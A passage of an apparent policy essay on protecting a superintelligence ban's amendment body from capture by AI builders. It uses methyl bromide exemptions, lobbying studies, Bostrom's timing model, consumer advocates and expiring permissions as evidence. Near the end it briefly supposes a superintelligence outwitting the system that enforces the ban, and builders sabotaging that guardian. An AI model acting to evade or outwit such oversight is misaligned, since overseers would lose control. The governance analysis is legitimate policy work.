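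The test for an alternative was generous to exemption seekers too. The expert committee said in 2010 that an alternative was not financially feasible if it cut a firm's gross margin by more than about 15% to 20%, according to *Retrospective evaluation of costs associated with methyl bromide critical use exemptions*. The sociologist Gareau argues that members had judged exemptions for an earlier group of chemicals by the needs of society, but judged methyl bromide exemptions by the market performance of particular users. He also found that industry interests largely dominated the non-government groups taking part.

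The situation changed because growers found other ways to kill pests, combining different chemicals with methods such as steam, grafting and growing plants without soil. E Magazine's *Strawberry Fields* quotes a spokesman for California's strawberry industry saying that growers had paid for research into alternatives, and a campaigner saying that the industry had relied on lobbying to keep the chemical available. Both were probably right, since a grower might sensibly fund research and lobby until the research succeeded, and then stop lobbying.

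NRDC gives much of the credit to the Obama administration, which cut the American requests quickly. But the exemption had already fallen by 55% between 2005 and 2009, and members approved the 2009 figure in 2007, when George W. Bush was president. Politics probably affected the speed of the decline more than its direction.

The need to reapply also helped the ban's defenders. A grower who won an exemption for 2005 had to win another for 2006, this time arguing that newer alternatives were inadequate too. That reversed the usual advantage, because exemptions expired unless users kept winning them.

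A different exemption shows what can happen without that pressure. The treaty has never limited methyl bromide for quarantine, where exporters fumigate goods to stop pests from crossing borders. Countries used about 8,000 tonnes this way in 2024, half the critical-use amount for 2005, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). Lobbying doesn't fully explain this, since the treatment protects farms and forests and some importing countries require it. Still, NRDC reported that the treaty's advisers thought alternatives existed for 40% of quarantine uses. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel was still reviewing them in its *Progress Report* (2026).

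The case is good evidence that a restriction can outlast a determined lobby, but superintelligence is harder to replace than a fumigant, which favours the builders. Strawberry growers don't much care how their pests die, so a substitute can satisfy them. Weaker AI could similarly satisfy a hospital that wanted new medicines, but not a government that wanted to be more powerful than its rivals, because anything that gave the same advantage would be just as dangerous.

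### How often does lobbying change policy?

Methyl bromide could be a lucky exception. To find out what usually happens, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues studied 98 issues in American federal politics for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and asked the lobbyists to name the last issue they had worked on, which brought in obscure disputes as well as famous ones. They then followed each issue for about four years.

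Policy had not changed at all on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, and on 58 it still had not changed after four. Money predicted the results about as well as a coin toss would have. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted 52% of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so 47% of the time.

Money may still help. Rich groups often had poor allies, who won or lost with them, and they tended to face rich opponents. One side had a large advantage in resources on only 19 of the 98 issues. That side won six of the seven times it was defending existing policy. It got some change in five of the twelve cases where it wanted change, which is no better than the rate for all the issues.

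Baumgartner and colleagues also estimated how several factors affected the defenders' chances while holding the others constant:

| Situation | Chance that defenders keep existing policy for two years |
|---|---|
| Defenders have relatively few resources (20th percentile) | 76% |
| Defenders have relatively many resources (80th percentile) | 94% |
| The president's administration is not pushing for change | 88% |
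| The president's administration is pushing for change | 29% |

The administration's position mattered far more than money, which matches what happened to American nuclear rules and chip exports. This suggests that if governments make up the amendment body, the risk depends mainly on whether a few powerful ones want the ban loosened. Lobbyists may matter most for their influence on those governments.

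The usual advantage of existing policy would protect a ban, but four years is short compared with how long a ban might have to last. If 40 of 98 policies change in four years, about 12% change each year on average, and at that rate a policy has about two chances in a million of lasting a century unchanged. This would be a bad estimate for an international ban, because many of the changes had nothing to do with loosening a restriction and Congress can act without a supermajority. It does show that existing policy can usually win over a few years and still lose eventually.

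Policy changed on 31% of the issues in the first two years and on only 15% of the remaining ones in the next two. This isn't strong evidence that policies become harder to change with age, because the easiest changes may have come first and lobbyists may have named issues that were about to come to a vote.

On most of the issues (62 of 98), lobbying had begun before the two years of the initial study and continued after them. A commentary from the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, interprets the results as a case for patience, because opposing groups block each other for years until policy suddenly changes and the better-prepared side benefits. The repeal of Prohibition fits that pattern well.

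The study's averages are also consistent with an elite that does better than most. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that a few well-established groups tend to get the policies they want even though total spending on the two sides cancels out. As Baumgartner and colleagues point out, existing policy may already reflect the victories of powerful groups, so their finding that money rarely changes policy doesn't show that policy is fair. A ban on superintelligence would be unusual because the existing policy would go against a rich industry.

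### There is no iron law

Stigler wrote that "as a rule" industries acquire regulation and that it is run mainly for their benefit. If that were always true, a ban on superintelligence would not need centuries of bad luck to fail. In *Capturing Regulatory Reality* (2016), Carrigan and Coglianese praise Stigler's method but say he suggested "nearly an iron law of business control that clearly does not exist".

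In a chapter on Stigler's article, Carrigan and Coglianese point to the many costly rules that businesses have fought and failed to stop. They also concede that a strict reading of the article is a little unfair, because Stigler wrote that large industries do not always get what they want. His evidence was also thin, since the states with long rail hauls may have allowed heavier trucks because they had fewer people per square mile and so less to fear from the trucks.

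Their other main example is the US deregulation of airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It went ahead although Stigler's theory implied that established firms valued the old barriers to entry, which counts against the idea that business always controls regulation. But the example offers a ban's supporters little reassurance, because restrictions were lifted even though some of the businesses they protected wanted to keep them.

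The inevitability argument also survives the criticism of Stigler. It requires only that builders always have some chance of winning, whereas an iron law would mean that they nearly always win. A lobby with a 1% chance of winning each year does not control policy in any ordinary sense, but it has a 63% chance of winning at least once in a century.

### What if the builders are right?

Loosening a ban isn't always a defeat, though it has counted as one so far. A ban can be wrong, or can become wrong as safety research advances, and the people it harms may be as scattered as the people it protects. Someone who will develop cancer in thirty years doesn't know that a superintelligence might have cured it. By the logic of free riding, these future patients will hardly lobby at all, and the builders may be the only organised group whose interests match theirs.

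Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest recent case that delay is costly. He considers only people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and compares superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise this to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy as long as

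(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Those figures compare building it now with never building it. When Bostrom lets the risk fall as safety research advances, the best choice is often to wait, but usually for less than ten years. If the risk is extremely high and research makes little or no progress, the best choice in his model is never to build it.

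The calculation would favor building a machine that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and let the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Most people would reject that bargain. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom says the position Bostrom's paper supports is abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom also leaves out people not yet born, though he stresses in a note posted with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a full judgment would have to consider other important factors. Extinction would prevent all future generations, so counting them can justify a far longer delay. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on an effective altruism forum, objects that the usual argument for delay treats the harm to people now living as negligible by comparison. That objection is fair, and the governments on an amendment body would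 find it hard to tell their own citizens that their lives barely counted.

If superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone alive, the expected loss would be roughly 820 million lives, or 13 years of ordinary deaths at Bostrom's daily figure. Even if superintelligence would otherwise end all death at once, a delay of up to 13 years would save lives on balance if it removed that risk. A delay of a century would not save lives on balance unless future generations counted too. Permanent refusal is therefore much harder to justify than a long pause, and it might be a mistake even if future generations count, if superintelligence could protect them from other catastrophes.

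The value of a pause also depends on when it happens and what people do with it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a period of rapid AI progress in which each new system adds some danger and safety research makes later systems less dangerous. In its main scenario, a month's pause at the start cuts the total hazard by 0.117, which multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.12. A month's pause after about month 16 does more harm than good, because the existing system is already dangerous and little risk remains for further safety research to prevent. If developers move computing power from other research to safety during the pause, the first month is worth more than twice as much.

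An early ban that allowed plenty of safety research would do well by this standard. To succeed, it would have to last only until people could build superintelligence safely. If each year there is a 1% chance of a bad loosening and a 4% chance that researchers solve the problem and the amendment body rightly lifts the ban, then the ban has an 80% chance of ending well. If the yearly chance of rightly lifting it is only 1%, the chance of ending well falls to 50%.

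These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but they illustrate a drawback of refusing every request. If a ban stopped safety research, or the amendment body ignored its findings, the chance of a good ending would fall to zero, and the ban could end only through a bad loosening.

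## What would make an amendment body harder to capture?

An amendment body has to refuse builders who only want profit, but lift the ban if researchers learn to build superintelligence safely. A supermajority rule makes any loosening less likely, justified or not, so the body would also need other kinds of safeguards.

In the lottery model of lobbying, the builders' chance of winning is *b*/(*b* + *d*), where *b* is the builders' largest stake and *d* is the defenders' largest stake, so a designer can try to shrink *b* or raise *d*. A designer can also change how close the body's members are to the builders and how long a bad decision lasts, which the model leaves out.

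### Making the builders wait

Suppose every loosening took effect 30 years after the vote. At a discount rate of 10%, a gain 30 years away is worth about 6% (1 ÷ 1.1³⁰) of the same gain today, so a $20 billion prize would be worth about $1.15 billion at the time of the vote. Against a safety funder with $5 billion at stake, the builders' chance of winning would fall from 80% to 19%.

But any catastrophe would be 30 years away too. A funder who also discounted at 10% would care only 6% as much about it, and the builders' chance would return to 80%. Delay therefore helps only if the defenders are more patient than the builders. A charity that cares about future generations plausibly would be, and if it discounted at 2%, the builders' chance would be about 29%. But a government that wanted lasting military superiority might be just as patient, in which case delay would do little.

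Delaying when an amendment takes effect might also make votes on it fairer. Vermeule's *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (2001) discusses rules that make self-interested officials act impartially by leaving them unsure who will gain. Many scholars think long-lasting rules do this, since nobody can foresee their own interests decades ahead. Vermeule is doubtful, because an official who cares mainly about the next few years will vote for whatever benefits them in those years, however long the rule lasts. A delay removes those near-term gains from the decision. For example, the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution postpones any change in Congress's pay until after the next House election, so a member who might lose that election can't tell whether a raise would go to them or their replacement.

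A delegate to the amendment body would also struggle to guess which AI companies will lead in 30 years. Governments would be less uncertain, because most expect to still exist then. Fear of blame helps make regulators cautious, but a delegate who retires before the loosening takes effect need not fear blame if it goes wrong.

The usual reply is that some changes can't wait. Vermeule calls a general delay rule "obviously fanciful" and thinks a ten-year delay on all legislation might be disastrous, since the laws in force would always be a decade out of date. He also cites Jon Elster's observation that people tend to demand constitutional change in a crisis, when there is no time to wait.

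Exempting reductions in the training limit from the delay would solve half of this problem, because the body could then tighten the ban at once. But loosening the ban can be urgent too. If researchers proved tomorrow that they could build superintelligence safely, about 1.9 billion people would die during a 30-year wait, many from diseases it might have cured. Far fewer people would die during a ten-year delay, but the prize for lobbying would keep 39% of its present value.

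### Taxing the gains and charging for the harm

A 90% tax on the profits from a loosening would cut each builder's prize from $20 billion to $2 billion and lower the builders' chance of winning against the same funder to 29%. It would also raise $90 billion from the five builders in the example. If that money went to the governments on the amendment body, they would have their own reason to loosen the ban, as Congress did in 1933 when it wanted liquor taxes. Dividing the money equally among eight billion people would be safer, because each person would get $11.25 and hardly anyone would lobby for that amount.

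The tax would have to be as hard to amend as the ban. Otherwise builders could accept it to get the ban loosened, then use their new profits to campaign against the tax. Even if the tax lasted, it could not share out any military advantage the builders gained.

Liability also reduces what builders gain from an exemption, by making them pay for any damage they cause. Suppose a new system has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so it would count the risk as only $5 billion. The amendment body could require insurance for the full amount, but if no insurer could cover $10 trillion, the requirement would amount to refusing the exemption. Liability is therefore better suited to exemptions where a company could pay for the worst outcome.

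### A paid opponent

Olson thought a large group would contribute to its own defence if someone forced its members to pay. Funding a public advocate through taxes does roughly this, since taxpayers who would never donate to a campaign pay for someone to argue their side.

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed a scheme of this kind called *tripartism*. They started from the dilemma that regulators and firms learn to cooperate when the same people deal with each other year after year, but such repeated contact also lets capture and corruption develop. They cite a study of 96 Australian agencies, which were more likely to cooperate with firms and avoid prosecutions if they oversaw a few companies in one industry, kept sending the same inspectors and hired many of those inspectors from the industry. An amendment body that heard from the same five laboratories for decades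 could easily develop the same kind of relationship with them.

Their solution is to add a public interest group as a third party, with three rights:

1. It sees all the information the regulator has.
2. It sits at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate.
3. It can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

The builders might capture this group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite want other groups to be able to compete for its seat. A group can have some effect even without attending. *Tripartism* (1991), an earlier article version, describes an Australian consumer federation that could join only about 50 standards committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for the drafts and minutes, which reminded the committee that the federation might still turn up.

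Ayres and Braithwaite call their case "purely theoretical". They designed the simplest version, which includes only one group, for enforcing settled rules, and thought it too narrow for making new ones. Changing a ban means making new rules, so an amendment body would need several groups. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and that their scheme is unlikely to make regulation serve the public better.

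### What utility advocates achieve

American electricity regulation provides some evidence. Since the early 1970s, 33 states have created public consumer advocates, who can take part in hearings on electricity prices and appeal the results. State commissions decide how much profit a utility may earn on its shareholders' money. The advocates have no vote, but commissions risk losing in court if they ignore the evidence an advocate presents.

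*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) studied 1,349 utility price reviews between 1980 and 2007. In states with a consumer advocate, commissions allowed utilities a return about 0.45 percentage points lower, against an average of 13.5%. That cost the average utility $7.9 million a year, or 3.7% of its operating income, but saved each household only $6.12. Hardly anyone would go to a hearing to save that much, but the average advocate's office went on behalf of all households for $1 million to $2 million a year.

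In a 2006 case, the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison asked for a return of 11%. The state's Citizens Utility Board hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for much less. The commission approved 10.045%, slightly below the 10.19% its staff had recommended.

States that care more about consumers may both create advocates and set lower returns, which would make advocates look more effective than they are. Fremeth and colleagues tried to allow for this by using the presence of a state ombudsman to predict which states had an advocate. The estimated effect rose to 0.83 points. This may still overstate the effect, because the same concern for consumers could also explain why a state has an ombudsman.

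They also found that advocates were associated with household bills that were $42 a year lower, at the expense of business customers, although most advocates are supposed to represent both. This result depends on only three states that created advocates after 1990, but it suggests that an advocate for "the public" may favour one part of it. The public affected by a ban includes future patients whom superintelligence might cure, and they might need their own advocate.

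Advocates have reduced utilities' profits, but not to a competitive level. In *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025) still find a significant gap between the returns regulators allow and several measures of the cost of capital.

### How big an advocate?

The lottery model gives a rough idea of how much money an advocate would need. If the advocate spends a fixed amount *Y* and the builders choose their best response, their chance of winning is

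1 − √(*Y*/*b*)

as long as *Y* is smaller than *b*. If *Y* is larger, they don't bother to compete.

| Advocate's budget | Builders' chance with a $20 billion prize | Builders' chance if a 30-year delay cuts the prize to $1.15 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 98% | 91% |
| $100 million | 93% | 71% |
| $1 billion | 78% | 7% |

An office with a utility advocate's budget would hardly matter in this model, and even a large office would be effective only if the prize were smaller. The model probably understates what an advocate can do, because it treats the amendment body as a lottery. The Illinois commission, by contrast, listened to an argument, and one good expert witness can cost very little.

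A government that finds an advocate annoying can cut its budget. Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished its advocate, but RMI, an American energy research group, cites state senators as saying that Georgia lost its office to budget cuts in 2008. Britain and New Zealand have independent climate watchdogs with a similar weakness, according to Verfassungsblog's *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (2022). A government could underfund them or refuse to appoint members, although it might suffer politically. Some states fund their advocates through a charge on utilities or their customers' bills (City Energy Project, 2022). Under a ban, a levy on permitted AI systems could fund an advocate in the same way, if the builders had no say in the size of the levy.

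The founders of a ban should create the advocate at the start. Holburn and Vanden Bergh found in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* that Democratic state governments were more likely to set up utility advocates when they were less sure of re-election, apparently to protect their policies from their successors.

The builders might also overload the advocate with meetings. Katz and Schneider (2023) report that utility advocates now have to follow working groups, task forces and legislative hearings as well as formal price cases. An amendment body could easily acquire a dozen technical subcommittees, too many for a small office to attend. One remedy would be a rule that no loosening is valid unless the advocate has seen the evidence and had time to respond. The AI guardian could check whether the rule had been followed without judging whether the loosening was wise.

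### Distance from the industry

User fees give drug companies a regular chance to bargain with the FDA, so an amendment body would be safer with a budget that did not depend on the builders. One possibility is an endowment, which should not be invested in chipmakers. At a real return of 3%, the body would need about $6.7 billion to spend $200 million a year.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes several other defences for an AI regulator: waiting periods before officials can join a laboratory, disclosure of private meetings, and enough in-house expertise to check what companies claim. In-house expertise may matter most, because evidence from American banking suggests that a job before office influences legislators more than the hope of one afterwards, and a waiting period after leaving office does nothing about earlier jobs.

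Keeping former laboratory staff off the body would deal with conflicts from members' earlier jobs, but the body would lose their knowledge of the industry. Vermeule describes this as a trade-off between information and neutrality, in which specialists understand an industry because they worked in it and still have friends there, while outsiders lack both the friends and the knowledge. Reiss (2012) adds that industry can help regulators avoid unintended consequences, and thinks the useful question is when a close relationship serves the public. A sensible compromise might be to let laboratory staff give evidence in public but not vote.

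The US Constitution offers a model for a narrow restriction on later jobs. Its Emoluments Clause bars members of Congress from taking any federal post that was created, or whose pay rose, during their current term. The restriction applies however they voted, so it does not bias the vote. An early draft would have kept members out of federal posts for up to a year after their terms, but some framers feared that this would put off talented people. Congress later got around the clause by cutting a post's pay back to its old level before the appointment. A similar rule could bar the amendment body's delegates from working for any company that benefited from a loosening passed during their term. Companies would probably look for ways around it, such as hiring delegates through a consultancy.

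A lottery could also help. If the body randomly chose the delegates to hear each request only after builders had filed it, the builders would not know in advance whom to lobby. Vermeule notes that ancient Greece and Rome used random selection but that the US Constitution never does so openly. Random selection would do little if all the delegates wanted to loosen the ban because their governments did.

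### Loosenings that expire

Methyl bromide exemptions mostly lasted one year, so growers had to keep proving that they needed them. An amendment body could make every loosening expire unless it voted to renew it, or let a smaller vote reverse a loosening than the body needed to adopt it. Both rules change how many governments the builders have to keep on their side. The table assumes a body of fifteen that needs twelve votes to loosen the ban:

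| How a loosening ends | Governments the builders must keep |
|---|---|
| Twelve votes to reverse it | 4 |
| Eight votes to reverse it | 8 |
| Four votes to reverse it | 12 |
| It expires unless twelve vote to renew it | 12 |

These rules also make a loosening less valuable to would-be builders. By Landes and Posner's formula, at a 10% interest rate, a loosening with a 20% chance of ending each year is worth about a quarter as much as a permanent one.

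Short terms would discourage useful projects as well as dangerous ones. A hospital would hesitate to rebuild its cancer service around a system that might be illegal next year. Five-year terms would be more practical, but a mistake could then do harm for five years.

The effect of an expiry date depends on which rule expires. Mehta recommends that AI oversight lapse unless legislators renew it, so that a regulator that has begun to abuse its power must win approval again. An expiry date on the ban would help the builders, because they would only have to block its renewal.

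Expiring permissions work for a fumigant because growers stop using it when the permission ends. A trained AI system is a file that people can copy, so when its permission ended, the guardian would have to find every copy. The engineers would also remember how they built it, which would make a secret second attempt easier. If the system were a superintelligence that could outwit the guardian, the body's next vote would make no difference.

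A time limit would still reduce the risk. If each year of loosened rules brought a 5% chance that someone would build an unsafe superintelligence, a two-year permission would carry a risk of about 10% and a ten-year one about 40%. But 10% is far too high, and no voting rule could reverse the result. Expiry is therefore a good safeguard for narrow medical systems but a poor one for the training runs the ban exists to prevent, and the body might not be able to tell beforehand which kind it was approving.

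### Would a second body do any better?

A designer who distrusts the amendment body might add a second body, such as a court or a panel of scientists, to review its decisions. Elhauge (1991), in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?*, criticises a similar argument, made by many legal scholars, that judges should defer less to legislation because interest groups distort it. Elhauge replies that interest groups can influence courts too. Free riding makes it hard for a large group to fund lawsuits, just as it makes lobbying hard, and the group's one advantage, its votes, doesn't help it in court.

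Elhauge thinks insulating the judges from politics does not solve this, because their opinions will partly reflect whoever was powerful when they were appointed and partly be unpredictable. A panel of scientists chosen in the first year of a ban might still be applying that year's assumptions decades later.

In Elhauge's hypothetical example of the danger, legislators make good decisions 80% of the time and judges 60%. Of 100 laws, 20 are bad, and the judges correctly strike down 12 of them. But they also strike down 32 of the 80 good ones, so their review does more harm than good, even though they are right more often than not.

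The example assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. If a bad law did more than about 2.7 times (32 ÷ 12) as much harm as a good law did good, the same error-prone judges would be worth having. A loosening that let someone build an unsafe superintelligence would easily exceed that ratio, while a narrow exemption for hospital software might not.

Elhauge also warns that adding a second body may not make capture harder. If that body can change the law itself, an interest group will go to whichever body is easier to win over. A ban can avoid this by letting the reviewers block a loosening but never grant one. The remaining objection, which Elhauge takes from Landes and Posner, is that extra hurdles make any victory harder to undo and therefore more valuable. To meet this objection, the hurdle would have to apply only to loosening the ban, not to restoring it.

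Elhauge's article is about courts and explicitly excludes reforms to the political process, so it isn't a direct argument against advocates or waiting periods. But its argument that a comparison is needed still applies to them.

### Capture by the ban's beneficiaries

Safeguards against the builders would give power to whoever wants the ban kept, and some of those people would have financial motives. A company that sold permitted AI could pay a friendly group to compete for the advocate's seat and, if it won, to object to every request from a better rival. The advocate's own staff would also have an interest in keeping the ban, since they would no longer be needed once superintelligence was safe.

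Ayres and Braithwaite don't think a private motive disqualifies a group. They suggest that car rental firms might be good guardians of car safety, because they know the product and suffer when it is bad. A permitted AI company that found a real flaw in a competitor's safety case could be useful in the same way. The risk from private motives is tolerable if the advocate can only object, must disclose its funders, and must show how a loosening would make unsafe superintelligence more likely. An advocate with a veto would be much more dangerous, because its funders could demand payment for not using it.

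### A body that can never say yes

Each extra safeguard also stops some good proposals. If a good proposal had an 80% chance of passing each of five independent safeguards, it would pass all five only about 33% of the time. Builders who saw no realistic hope of approval would have reason to try something else, such as sabotaging the guardian or helping to install governments that would replace the whole amendment body. India's legislators bypassed the courts, and Japan left the whaling commission. A government that believed a rival was about to gain control of the guardian would be more desperate than either.

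Mehta argues that rules that visibly relax in calm periods are more likely to survive changes of government than rules that only tighten. Verfassungsblog argues that software-enforced commitments need some means of release even more than ordinary laws do, because courts, parliaments and civil disobedience have less effect on code.

The amendment body could reduce the temptation to lobby it by publishing in advance what evidence would persuade it. The FAA did this to some extent when it gave noise as the reason for banning supersonic flight over land. Boom Supersonic therefore had a reason to spend money on a quieter technique as well as on lobbying.
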